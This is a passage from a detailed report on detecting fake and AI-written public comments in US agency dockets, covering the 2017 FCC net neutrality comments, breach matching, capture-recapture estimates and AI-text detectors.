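The nine bursts also leave out most of the fraud. None of them consisted of the student's comments, although the Technology Policy Institute found that comments with disposable addresses tended to arrive in large batches. The check would not catch a fraudster who spread comments over weeks.

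The timestamps also contain errors. The FCC had announced that it would not accept comments from 12 to 18 May. Pew counted more than 93,000 from that week, but its list of bursts includes 166,716 on the evening of 18 May alone. The data include separate submission and receipt dates, and mixing them may explain the difference. Two bursts six days apart each have exactly 86,237 comments. Someone may have uploaded one file twice, which would fit BuzzFeed News's finding that about 400,000 of Media Bridge's comments were exact duplicates.

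The order of arrival can also look suspicious. Common Dreams (2017) published a press release saying that many of 450,000 identical comments against net neutrality had arrived in alphabetical order. A program working through a stolen list would produce this pattern, but so would an organisation uploading its own sorted membership list.

Signing times are more informative than file arrival times, but they are usually in the campaign's own records. LCX also supplied more than 17,000 letters to Texas lawmakers in 2017 supporting school-choice subsidies. BuzzFeed News found in its data that people were as likely to have signed at 3 am as at 3 pm. If 17,000 signatures were spread evenly over the day, each hour would get about 708, with a standard deviation of 26, whereas real people sign far less often at night. All 11 signers from the town of Keene had used internet addresses belonging to a Major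 League Baseball company based in New York.

### Matching to leaked databases

People began comparing commenters' details with stolen data soon after the docket opened. Pressman (2017) reported in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules* that one comment had arrived 440,000 times, apparently under names from hacked email lists. BuzzFeed News ran a much more careful test two years later.

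BuzzFeed News' *Analysis of comments submitted to three FCC public dockets* (2019) checked email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a website that lists the data breaches in which an address has appeared. It sampled 1,000 addresses from each of the eight uploaders with at least 10,000 different addresses, and 10,000 from Media Bridge. In Media Bridge's sample, 94 percent of the addresses had appeared in a single breach, of a company called Modern Business Solutions. No other major uploader's figure was above 50 percent. Sampling error is about half a percentage point for Media Bridge's figure and at most 3 points for the others.

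Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match rate was a sign of validity, because most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. That is a reasonable objection to breach matching in general, and the other uploaders provide an answer. If b is the match rate among genuine commenters and s is the share of a batch that someone copied from the breach, the observed rate m is

m = s + (1 − s) × b

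so s = (m − b) / (1 − b). Even if b were 50 percent, the highest rate for any other uploader, s would be (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 88 percent. The true share is probably higher, because 50 percent is a generous estimate of b.

The website tests only email addresses, so the reporters compared 100 randomly chosen comments with the leaked records. Names and street addresses also matched, including one address with underscores in place of spaces. In an interview with The Verge (2019), a BuzzFeed News reporter said that all three details matched exactly for more than 94 percent of the comments. The published test established the 94 percent for email addresses only.

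The reporters also compared odd names with the leaked data. A comment from "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, had the same details. Media Bridge replied that every campaign attracts such names, and that the docket also contained 15 comments from "Barack Obama". Only one of those 15 matched the leaked data, and Media Bridge had uploaded it.

Of about 100,000 names and addresses on comments in the 2016 proceeding on cable boxes, 99.9 percent reappeared in the net neutrality docket a year later. Loyal supporters do sign more than one letter, but for these comments to be genuine, nearly everyone would have had to agree again and type their details identically. BuzzFeed News's matching rule treats "123 Smith Street" and "123 Smith St." as different addresses.

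The text evidence pointed to the same batch. The reporter told the Center for Public Integrity that the 1.3 million synonym-template comments Kao had identified made up a huge part of Media Bridge's upload.

Breach matching is weak evidence about any one comment, because up to half of the addresses submitted by some other uploaders were in the same breach. It works on batches and needs a comparison group. It also fails when the fraudster's list has never leaked, and Fortune (2021) reported that lead generators other than LCX had used their own lists. The breach accounts for only about 16 percent of the industry's fakes.

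### What the public record leaves out

The FCC's docket was unusually easy to check. At eight of the ten agencies that GAO studied, only a minority of comments included an email address, so checks for disposable addresses or matches in leaked databases would miss most comments. EPA's form had no field for a name, so of the checks described here, only timing would work unless commenters signed their text.

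Some agencies, such as the SEC, post one copy of a duplicated letter and a tally, and the Labor Department's Employee Benefits Security Administration may do the same. An analyst then sees one name and one filing time where there may have been thousands. GAO found in 2019 that some agencies keep other comments outside the public system, in places such as email archives.

By late 2023 the ten agencies had acted on GAO's advice to describe their data better. The FCC's system now has a data dictionary that shows whether the agency verifies each field. Researchers can use it to identify unverified fields, but it does not make the data in them more reliable.

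Even the data from the 2017 docket are incomplete and partly altered. Some organisations filed a single PDF containing many signatures, and BuzzFeed News left these out because the formats varied too much for it to separate the signatures. The FCC sometimes altered the text of comments, for example by adding a file name, and a few very small uploads seem never to have reached the public site. Before publishing its files, BuzzFeed News replaced names and email addresses with random codes to protect people whose identities had been misused, so other researchers can count repeats in those files but can't rerun the breach match.

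The server logs were the hardest record to get. They hold the internet address and User-Agent header for each comment. The header is a line describing the sender's device and browser. Together these can show that one computer sent thousands of comments under different names. They can also make honest activity look suspicious, because an advocacy website may forward all its visitors' comments from one server. People in an office or library often share an address too, though the header helps to tell them apart. A fraudster can avoid the check by routing comments through many addresses.

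The *New York Times* asked for the logs in June 2017. After more than a year of negotiation, it narrowed its request to IP addresses, User-Agent headers and their timestamps, and it sued in September 2018. The FCC first argued that it would have to create new records, but dropped this argument when it found that it had a log containing the data. It then argued that releasing the data would invade commenters' privacy, since advertisers could combine IP addresses with other information to build personal profiles. It also said that extracting the data would be burdensome and the results unreliable.

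Judge Lorna Schofield ruled for the newspaper in April 2020. She called the privacy question "extremely close" and assumed, without deciding, that commenters had a substantial privacy interest. She found that the public's interest in learning whether fraud had corrupted the process outweighed that interest. She rejected the agency's claim of burden because it had not shown that writing a short program would take unreasonable effort. She also found little risk of unreliable data, since more than 99 percent of the comments filed in the period concerned net neutrality.

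In *FCC withdraws 2nd Circuit appeal about net neutrality commentators*, Blutstein reports that the FCC withdrew its appeal in September 2020 and agreed to provide the data. By then the repeal was almost three years old. The request covered only 26 April to 7 June 2017, so the data could not explain the July bursts and would miss many of the comments with disposable addresses, which the Technology Policy Institute found increasing in July and August.

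## Capture-recapture: estimating the fakes that no check found

Every check misses some fakes. A contact survey can find only impersonated people who answer, and a search for disposable email addresses finds mostly invented people. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists of fakes to estimate how many fakes are on neither.

### From ducks to comments

Ecologists use the method to count animals that they cannot see all at once. A biologist catches some ducks, marks them and lets them go. Later she catches a second group. If half of that group have marks, she probably marked about half of all the ducks the first time. Nichols (2022), in *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, traces the calculation to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France. It takes its usual name, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, from two biologists who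 later worked on waterfowl and plaice. If n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both, the population is

N = n1 × n2 / m

In a docket, the population is the fraudulent comments and the catches are lists of them. List A could hold comments that an analyst has shown to be fake from their names, addresses or filing times, and list B could hold comments that the people named on them deny sending. If list A has 400 comments, list B has 300, and 150 are on both, then half of list B is also on list A. List A therefore presumably holds half of all the fakes, and the estimated total is N = 400 × 300 / 150 = 800. The two lists together contain 550 comments, which leaves an estimated 250 fakes that neither check found. In a docket of 5,000 comments, the estimated prevalence is 16 percent, compared with the 11 percent that the checks found.

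The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version that corrects for this:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 798, almost the same. With lists of 20 and 15 and an overlap of three, it gives 83 instead of 100. The usual 95 percent margin of error for Chapman's version is

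margin = 1.96 × √[(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

which is 71 in the larger example, so the interval runs from about 730 to 870.

The estimate is a special case of the correction for an imperfect flag. The overlap gives the sensitivity of list A (150/300, or 0.5), and the specificity must be 1 because every comment on the list has to be fake.

The large advantage of this approach over a survey alone is that the analyst does not need the survey's response rate. If only a tenth of impersonated people reply, list B gets shorter, but the share of it that is also on list A need not change. The estimate holds as long as the people who reply are as likely to be on list A as the people who don't.

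### Four assumptions

*Estimating undiagnosed dementia in England using capture recapture techniques*, which applies the method to medical records, gives four assumptions. For a docket they are:

1. The population is fixed, so no fakes enter or leave the docket between the making of the two lists.
2. The analyst can tell correctly which comments are on both lists.
3. The lists are independent, so being on one does not change a fake's chance of being on the other.
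4. Every fake has the same chance of being on a given list.

The population is fixed once the comment period has closed, provided that both lists come from the same copy of the docket.

Matching is easier in a docket than in medical records, because agencies' systems usually give each comment its own number. It is harder if one list holds people instead of comments, as New York's complaint page did. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, studied matches missed because clerks mistyped records, which make the overlap look too small and the estimate too large. If an analyst missed 30 of the 150 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 800 to 1,000.

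*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measures how much poor matching reduces the reliability of estimates. The paper estimates how many actions by AI agents are missing from all of several incomplete software logs, in experiments where the true number is known. Matching records by exact identifiers produced intervals that contained the true number about 95 percent of the time in each of two test environments. Matching them by their descriptions of what the action did lowered that rate to 89 percent in one environment and 40 percent in the other.

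A genuine comment that gets onto list A by mistake also inflates the estimate, because nobody will deny submitting it, so it cannot be in the overlap. Wildlife biologists have the same problem when errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that they never catch again, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If 100 of the 400 comments on list A were genuine, the true number of fakes would be 300 × 300 / 150 = 600, not 800. Flagged comments are therefore suitable as a list only after someone has confirmed that they are fake.

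### When the two lists find different kinds of fakes

Independence and equal chances of detection are much harder to achieve in a docket. Suppose a docket has 1,000 fakes, half impersonating real people and half using fictitious identities. A check of names and addresses (list A) finds 20 percent of the impersonations and 70 percent of the fictitious identities. A survey (list B) finds 60 percent of the impersonations and none of the fictitious identities, since invented people cannot answer.

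| Kind of fake | True number | List A | List B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated | 500 | 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Fictitious identity | 500 | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 300 | 60 |

The estimate is 450 × 300 / 60 = 2,250, more than twice the true number. Chapman's version gives an interval of about 1,760 to 2,680, which is far above the true number. In a docket of 10,000 comments, the analyst would report a reasonable-looking prevalence of about 22 percent when the true figure is 10 percent.

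The estimate can also be too low. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 fakes are careless and each check finds 60 percent of them, while the other 500 are careful and each check finds only 10 percent. Each list then has 350 comments, with 185 on both, and the estimate is 662. Sending the survey first to people whose comments already look suspicious also lowers the estimate, because it enlarges the overlap.

A single formula covers these cases. If a is a fake's chance of being on list A and b its chance of being on list B, the estimate for a large docket comes out at

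N × (average of a) × (average of b) / (average of a × b)

If every fake has the same chance b of being on list B, b cancels and the estimate is correct, even if some fakes are much more likely than others to be on list A. Only one list needs to give every fake an equal chance, so the analyst can put most of the effort into that list.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes a similar failure in an unrelated field. Researchers searched a set of mathematical texts for citations by label and by name. An author needs only one kind of citation, so just 21.4 percent of the citations by label also turned up by name. The formula implied that the searches had found 27 to 35 percent of all the links, but the paper treats that range only as a conditional guideline. Fake comments are similar because a fraudster needs only one kind of identity, real or invented.

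The error would have been extreme in the 2017 FCC docket, because almost none of its 7.7 million comments with disposable email addresses were impersonated. If a survey had found 100 impersonated comments and none of them had a disposable address, Chapman's formula would have given an estimate of 778 million fakes in a docket of 22 million comments.

### Splitting the fakes and adding lists

The simplest remedy is to estimate each kind of fake separately. For the impersonated comments in the table, 100 × 300 / 60 gives 500, which is correct. List B contains no fictitious comments, so estimating those requires another check that can find invented people, such as a search for reused text. If that check found 200 fictitious comments, 140 of them also on list A, the estimate would be 350 × 200 / 140, or 500. Separate estimates work only if the analyst can tell an invented person from a real one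 who has moved.

A third list also makes it possible to allow for dependence between the lists. Suppose list C catches 40 percent of the fakes in the table, whatever their kind. The expected counts are:

| Found by | Comments |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24 |
| A and B only | 36 |
| A and C only | 156 |
| B and C only | 96 |
| A only | 234 |
| B only | 144 |
| C only | 124 |
| None | unknown |

A log-linear model treats the logarithm of each count as a sum of terms. There is a base term, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would predict, and one for all three lists together. That makes eight terms, but there are only seven counts, so the analyst sets the three-way term to zero. The number of fakes on no list is then

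(24 × 234 × 144 × 124) / (36 × 156 × 96) = 186

The numerator multiplies the number of comments on all three lists by the three counts of comments on exactly one list. The denominator multiplies the three counts of comments on exactly two lists. The lists contain 814 different comments, and adding the estimated 186 that are on no list gives 1,000, the true number.

Setting the three-way term to zero assumes that lists A and B are linked equally strongly among fakes on list C and fakes not on it. With only two lists, the same step assumes that they are independent, as *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) shows. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, quote the warning that such an assumption "can neither be learned from data nor tested". The three-way assumption holds in the example because list C finds both kinds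 of fakes at the same rate. If list C found 60 percent of the impersonated comments and 20 percent of the fictitious ones, the estimate would be about 1,213. That is much closer to the true total than 2,250, but the estimated number of undetected fakes, 397, would still be more than twice the true 184.

Nobody can test the assumption that the three-way term is zero, but the analyst can report how much the estimate depends on it. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* proposes limiting the size of the term instead of setting it to zero. If the estimate of 186 undetected fakes could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the total would lie between 907 and 1,186.

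Wesson, Das and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating a Targeted Minimum Loss-Based Estimator for Capture-Recapture Analysis* that small counts can also make log-linear models produce implausible estimates. Analysts with several lists must also choose which pair terms to keep, and the choice can change the answer. When Binette and Steorts reanalysed data on victims of modern slavery in the United Kingdom, a very slightly stricter rule for keeping a pair term changed the interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

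Another remedy, the lower bound proposed by the statistician Anne Chao, aims only for a minimum. For two lists it is

N ≥ n + f1² / (4 × f2)

where n is the number of different fakes found, f1 the number on exactly one list and f2 the number on both. The bound allows for some fakes being harder to find than others, on the reasoning that those missed altogether are probably the hardest. In the example with careless and careful fakes, it gives 515 + 330² / (4 × 185), or 662, which is a correct minimum for a true 1,000. But in the example with impersonated and fictitious identities, it gives 2,344. The bound works when the checks tend to find the same easy fakes, and it fails when each finds a different kind. The only minimum that survives in every case is the number of confirmed fakes, 690 in that example.

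Analysts can also measure a check's sensitivity directly by planting decoys. Nichols describes how researchers in New York placed people at 41 of 103 sites that homeless people used, then sent census staff to count everyone there. The staff found 48 percent of the planted people, so the researchers scaled up the count. An analyst could add invented fakes to a private copy of a docket and run the text and metadata checks on it. This would not work for a survey, and the accuracy of the result would depend on how closely the decoys resembled real fakes.

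### Estimating the size of a stolen list or text generator

Repeats can also show how large a stock of names or sentences a fraudster was drawing on. If a program picks at random from L names, any two of its comments have a 1 in L chance of sharing a name. A batch of r comments contains r × (r − 1) / 2 pairs, so if c of those pairs match,

L ≈ r × (r − 1) / (2 × c)

This is capture-recapture within a single batch, with each comment serving as a recapture of the ones before it.

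The method suits text generators well. The Technology Policy Institute found a sentence with rotating keywords in one letter supporting the 2017 repeal that could produce more than 1,440 versions. If a program chose among 1,440 versions at random, 200 comments would form 19,900 pairs, and about 14 pairs would match. An analyst who counted 14 matches without having the template would estimate 1,421 versions, with a standard error of about 27 percent. With 1,000 comments, there would be about 350 matches, and the standard error would fall to about 5 percent.

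Whole comments repeat much less often than sentences. Quartz reported that the generator behind 1.3 million of the comments for repeal had around 20 slots. With three options per slot, it could produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different texts, so only about 240 pairs of the 1.3 million comments should be identical. This fits Kao's finding that almost none were. A generator with ten such slots could produce only 59,049 texts, and each would have appeared about 22 times on average.

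Unseen names are easiest to estimate in the California student's comments, because his 50,508 identities appeared about 150 times each on average. If his software chose names at random from a pool, the chance that it never used a given name is practically zero, so the pool held only those 50,508.

Lead generators do not choose names at random. A program that works through a stolen list in order never repeats a name, so the formula gives no answer. Comparing two batches can also mislead. Nearly all the names from the 2016 cable-box proceeding reappeared in 2017, apparently mostly among the roughly 1.5 million that LCX supplied. Because LCX had deliberately reused its earlier list, Lincoln–Petersen would put the pool at about 1.5 million names, however many records the breach contained.

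If some names come up more often than others, the estimate is too low. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, used repeat participants to estimate that a typical research laboratory could reach about 7,300 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and that half of them left and were replaced within about seven months. The whole marketplace had far more workers, so the figure describes the people a laboratory is likely to meet. Similarly, an estimate of a fraudster's pool of names covers the names in regular use, and it can be out of date a year later.

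Even a rough estimate of the pool of names can help to identify their source, because a leaked list smaller than the estimated pool cannot be the only source. Fortune (2017) reported that an analyst, Fossett, had checked a random sample of 1,000 suspect FCC comments and found almost 76 percent of the names in lists of hacked email accounts. About two-thirds of the matches came from a single list stolen from River City Media. BuzzFeed News later traced LCX's names to a different breach, and many people's details are in both.

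### Uses on hidden fraud and crime

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for a public docket. The method requires knowing which comments are on each list, and the best lists, GAO's survey answers and New York's files, are private. Researchers have groups of similar comments, but these cannot serve as a list of fakes. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on comments to 44 federal agencies, treats clusters of more than 100 similar comments as likely organised campaigns, and most such campaigns are probably genuine.

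The closest published use on online fraud is *Fishing for phishes* (2007), which used two organisations' reports over 80 days to estimate the number of phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. Phishers keep changing their web addresses, so the researchers grouped similar sites into scams and also counted blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. They estimated that the two reports together captured about 40 percent of the scams but 80 percent of the address blocks. An analyst studying a docket could likewise count comments, identities or campaigns and get a different share each time. No outside count of phishing seems to have been available to test either figure.

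Criminologists have used the method more often. Nichols cites a study that used data on about 6,000 men arrested in Washington, D.C., in 1974 and 1975 to estimate that the city had about 30,000 offenders. In *An Overview of Research Methods to estimate the (financial) magnitude of fraud*, Lensvelt-Mulders, van Gils and van der Heijden (2001) include capture-recapture on police files among the main ways to estimate hidden fraud, and advise that combining methods is often better than using only one.

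Statisticians have disputed such figures for almost two centuries. According to Binette and Steorts, Adolphe Quetelet, an early champion of the method for censuses, gave it up after a critic questioned its assumptions. Binette and Steorts tested the method on data about modern slavery by treating one organisation's list as the whole population. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 victims, 40 of whom also appeared on other organisations' lists, and the test was whether the overlaps among those other lists would produce an estimate close to 94. Across the tests, the typical estimate was 14 to 39 percent too low, depending on the model, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true total in 60 to 90 percent of cases. Binette and Steorts found this encouraging but cautioned that the test sets were small and left out the victims who are hardest to find.

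Theodoro's experiments with AI agents are a stricter test, because a separate program counted every action. In the main experiment, the software that carried the logs repeatedly crashed and restarted, and the estimate combined the logs with a record of what the actions had changed. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside as unreliable count as failures. Without the record of changes, the interval from the two remaining logs was correct in only 10 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had interrupted both logs at the same moments, so they tended to miss the same actions.

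In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the record of changes could not show. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell to 19 percent, although the intervals were barely wider than before. An estimate for a docket has the same weakness if one of the lists comes from a survey, because the survey misses invented commenters. Someone with access to New York's files could measure the effect in an actual docket by treating the 17.8 million identified fakes as the whole population and testing how close estimates from two or three incomplete lists come to that number.

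## Testing for AI-written text

Language models can word every comment differently, so their comments contain few of the repeated phrases found in the fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017. Analysts have therefore begun to test whether AI wrote a comment, regardless of whose name is on it. These tests estimate the share of a docket that is AI-written, which can be much higher or lower than the share that is fraudulent. They are least reliable when a docket contains little AI text.

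### Weiss's 1,001 comments to Medicaid

Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes an experiment he ran in October 2019, when the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) was taking comments on Idaho's application to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss was an undergraduate at the time and called himself "a very novice coder" in the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

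Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, after replacing the names of those states, their cities and their governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

A program on Weiss's laptop filed 1,001 comments over about four days. The website blocked the laptop after 897 comments, but Weiss still filed the rest. Other people sent 809 comments, so the program's comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss had put a code at the end of each of his comments. When the comment period closed, he gave CMS a list and withdrew them all. CMS later said it had added safeguards to its comment system, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023).

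Weiss also tested whether people could tell the comments apart. He recruited online workers and kept the 108 who passed a preliminary test on easier examples. Each judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 machine-written and 50 human ones. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. They correctly identified 31 percent of the machine-written comments and 67 percent of the human ones. Everyone who saw a comment from an invented physician thought a person had written it. Some real comments contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]", and most raters attributed one of these to a bot, although people pasting a form letter probably left the words in.

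These judgements are useless for flagging machine-written comments. The raters called 31 percent of the machine's comments and 33 percent of the human ones machine-written, so they would flag about a third of any docket, whatever the true share. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 0.98, close to the sum of 1 at which the correction formula fails.

The test was hard for the raters in some ways. Weiss had removed the model's worst comments, all the texts were under 500 characters, and the raters spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. Agency staff who know the subject might do better. But later models write far more fluently than GPT-2, which Weiss used.

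### What clustering loses

Language models choose words with some randomness, so their comments rarely share the long repeated sequences that clustering relies on. Weiss noted that analysts could identify the 2017 template comments afterwards, but might find nothing to match in generated text like his. Grouping texts by meaning, using embeddings, would put his comments beside genuine ones that made the same argument.

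Generated comments can still repeat each other. Two of those that Weiss printed open with the same 20-word sentence. The model probably learned it from a form letter among its training comments, so a search for that sentence in other dockets would also find real letters.

A comment's content might also help show whether AI wrote it. *DOCKET*, the benchmark built on federal comments, also asked language models how 558 sets of proposed rules should change. Between 65 and 82 percent of the models' styles and ways of framing an argument matched those of real commenters on the same proposal, but only 18 to 30 percent of their specific points did. One model recommended modifying the proposal in 86 percent of its points, compared with 44 percent for people, and opposed it in 5 percent, compared with 30 percent for people. Personal experience was also much rarer than in human comments.

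A docket full of mild procedural suggestions might therefore contain a lot of AI text. But the benchmark's basic prompt did not tell the models which side to take, whereas a campaign would. Weiss's model, trained on real comments, produced plenty of outright opposition and made-up personal stories.

### Classifying each comment

A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) describes two main designs. One measures how predictable the words are to a language model, because machine text tends to use likely words. It works best with access to the model that wrote the text, which analysts seldom have. The other trains a classifier on texts known to be written by humans or machines. The classifier can do badly on models and kinds of writing that were not in its training examples. Some detectors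 have also wrongly flagged text by people writing in a second language. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy.

The false-positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector flags, is the easier error rate to measure. Researchers can run the detector on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI writing became common. Pew Research Center ran a detector called Open Pangram on web pages from 2021 and 2022, and the detector flagged about 1.1 percent of pages on .com sites and 0.2 to 0.4 percent of pages on .gov sites. The .gov samples had only a few hundred pages each, so each .gov figure reflects just one or two flagged pages.

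Petitions are more like public comments than most web pages are. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a petition website that added an AI writing tool. Its detection method flagged 9.4 percent of 203 petitions from before the tool was added and 53.3 percent of 214 from after. Some people may have used ChatGPT to write the earlier petitions, so 9.4 percent is best read as an upper bound on the false-positive rate.

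Miss rates are harder to measure because there is no period in which all comments are known to be AI-written. Researchers have to generate the test texts themselves, and a detector that catches those may miss text from another model or text that a person has revised.

*MixDetect* (2026), a detector that sorts texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, scored 0.916 on macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of each kind of text that it finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the three kinds. If both shares were equal, the detector would miss about 8 percent of each kind on average. Some of those errors would be between AI-edited and AI-generated text, so it might mistake a smaller share of AI texts for human writing. It could also do worse on comments from a real docket than in the developers' test.

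*MixDetect* also treats AI editing as a matter of degree. It estimates whether AI changed each word and how heavily, then multiplies the share of the text that was edited by the average intensity of the editing. A comment that was half edited at an average intensity of 0.4 would score 0.2. The score rose when AI edited a text further, fell when a person revised AI text, and hardly changed when one person edited another's writing. This score is more informative than a yes-or-no label for comments that people draft with AI help.

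### When few comments are AI-written

The correction formula works for these detectors, but in a docket with little AI text, false positives can outnumber correctly flagged AI comments. For example, in a docket of 10,000 comments, 100 of them AI-written, a detector that catches 90 percent of AI comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones would flag 90 AI comments and 99 human ones. The table shows the estimates an analyst would get by assuming three different false-positive rates, of which the middle one is correct.

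| True AI share | Flagged | Estimate if 2% assumed | Estimate if 1% assumed | Estimate if 0.2% assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | −0.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 36.6% | 39.3% | 40.0% | 40.5% |

The choice of rate hardly matters when the true share is 40 percent, but at 1 percent it moves the estimate from below zero to almost twice the true figure. The rates in the table differ from each other by less than Pew's rate differs from the petition study's, so an analyst can't estimate a small share with a rate borrowed from other kinds of writing.

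Using the wrong miss rate changes the estimated share of AI comments roughly in proportion, so it matters most when a docket contains a lot of AI text. An analyst who thought the detector caught only 70 percent of AI comments would estimate 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent in the first docket, and 52 percent instead of 40 percent in the last.

Two FCC proceedings are a real example of a low rate of AI-written comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran the detector Pangram on all 144 comments in the two proceedings, one on moving telephone networks to internet technology and the other on satellite licensing. Pangram classified 131 (91 percent) as fully human, 11 as containing some AI text and two as fully AI-generated.

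With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, one or two false alarms would be normal among 144 human comments, so the two flagged comments could both be false alarms. The exact confidence interval for the flagged share runs from 0.2 to 4.9 percent, so a widespread problem is unlikely in these dockets. But most of the commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and the institute warned that flooding was more likely in proceedings that attract mass campaigns.

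The number of comments counted as AI-written depends on how an analyst treats filings with mixed scores. Pangram divided a long submission from the satellite company Embratel TVSAT into 17 overlapping passages. The first seven, which include the company's background and its arguments on foreign ownership, scored 4 percent or less for AI. Seven of the last nine, mostly on routine technical rules, scored above 50 percent. The overall score was 35 percent. An analyst could reasonably count this filing as human-written, as AI-written, or as about a third of an AI-written comment.

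### A docket where the share was high

Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)*, reports a much larger share for an Education Department docket on student aid. Lambert is the marketing director of Originality.ai, which sells the detector she used. Of the docket's 1,124 comments, 707 had at least 100 words, and the detector flagged 215 of these (30.4 percent) as AI-written.

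False positives alone are unlikely to explain this result. If the detector had a false-positive rate of 9.4 percent, the petition study's ceiling, and caught 90 percent of AI text, the corrected share would still be 26 percent. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would be 33 percent. Misses could matter more, because if the detector caught only 60 percent of AI comments, the true share would be 50 percent. Federal dockets contain millions of comments from before ChatGPT, and testing the detector on them would have given a false-positive rate for similar writing, but neither Lambert nor the Technology Policy Institute reports doing so.

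The 30 percent figure also excludes the 417 comments with fewer than 100 words. The flagged share of the whole docket would be 19 percent if none of them contained AI text and 56 percent if all of them did. Short comments are probably less often AI-written, since people rarely need help writing two sentences, so the lower end seems more likely.

Flagged comments averaged 250 words and the others 185, so the 30 percent of comments that were flagged contained about 37 percent of the words. A method that counts words or sentences would give a higher figure for the same docket than one that counts comments.

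Lambert's breakdown by topic is weaker. She found that 84 percent of the flagged comments used words related to eligibility and concluded that AI text was concentrated on the most important policy questions. That would follow only if a smaller share of the human comments used those words, and she doesn't report that share. Longer comments also match more keywords.

### Estimating a share for the whole corpus

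An analyst who wants only the total can skip the individual judgements. The method, which Liang, Izzo and colleagues published in 2024, treats a collection of texts as a mixture:

(1 − α) × human distribution + α × AI distribution

Here α is the AI-written share, and each distribution describes how often words appear in one kind of text. The analyst needs reference sets of human and AI texts, and then finds the α that best fits the word frequencies in the target collection.

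One word is enough to show how it works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1 percent of human sentences and 2.1 percent of AI sentences, and in 0.5 percent of the sentences in a docket. Then

α = (0.5 − 0.1) / (2.1 − 0.1) = 0.2

so 20 percent of the docket's sentences are AI-written. This is the correction formula again, with the word as a very weak flag: its sensitivity is 2.1 percent and its false-positive rate 0.1 percent.

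A single word would give a noisy estimate, so the full method uses many. In the 2024 paper these were adjectives, because they gave the most stable results. For each word t, the analyst measures the share of human sentences that contain it, p(t). The probability of a whole sentence x under human writing, P(x), is the product of p(t) for every listed word in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every listed word that is absent. The AI references give Q(x) in the same way. The estimate is the α that maximises

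Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

summed over all the sentences in the collection.

Liang and colleagues tried this on peer reviews for AI conferences. In reviews for one conference in 2024, sentences were almost 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous". They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for four conferences. In their tests, the method's error was about a third that of existing detectors on familiar kinds of text and less than a quarter on unfamiliar kinds.

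*The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, examined 687,241 consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which are close to public comments. It also examined company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. The human-written reference texts came from 2021, or 2019 for the United Nations. From January 2022 onwards, the study sampled up to 2,000 texts per month, or per quarter for the United Nations.

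The method was tested on mixtures of human texts from before ChatGPT and AI-assisted texts, with known AI-assisted shares from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 2.5 points. The estimates were always within 3.3 percentage points of the true share.

| Texts | Latest estimate of AI-assisted share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Company press releases, on the site with the highest share | 23.8% | September 2024 |
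| United Nations press releases | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Job advertisements from small organisations | up to about 10% | October 2023 |

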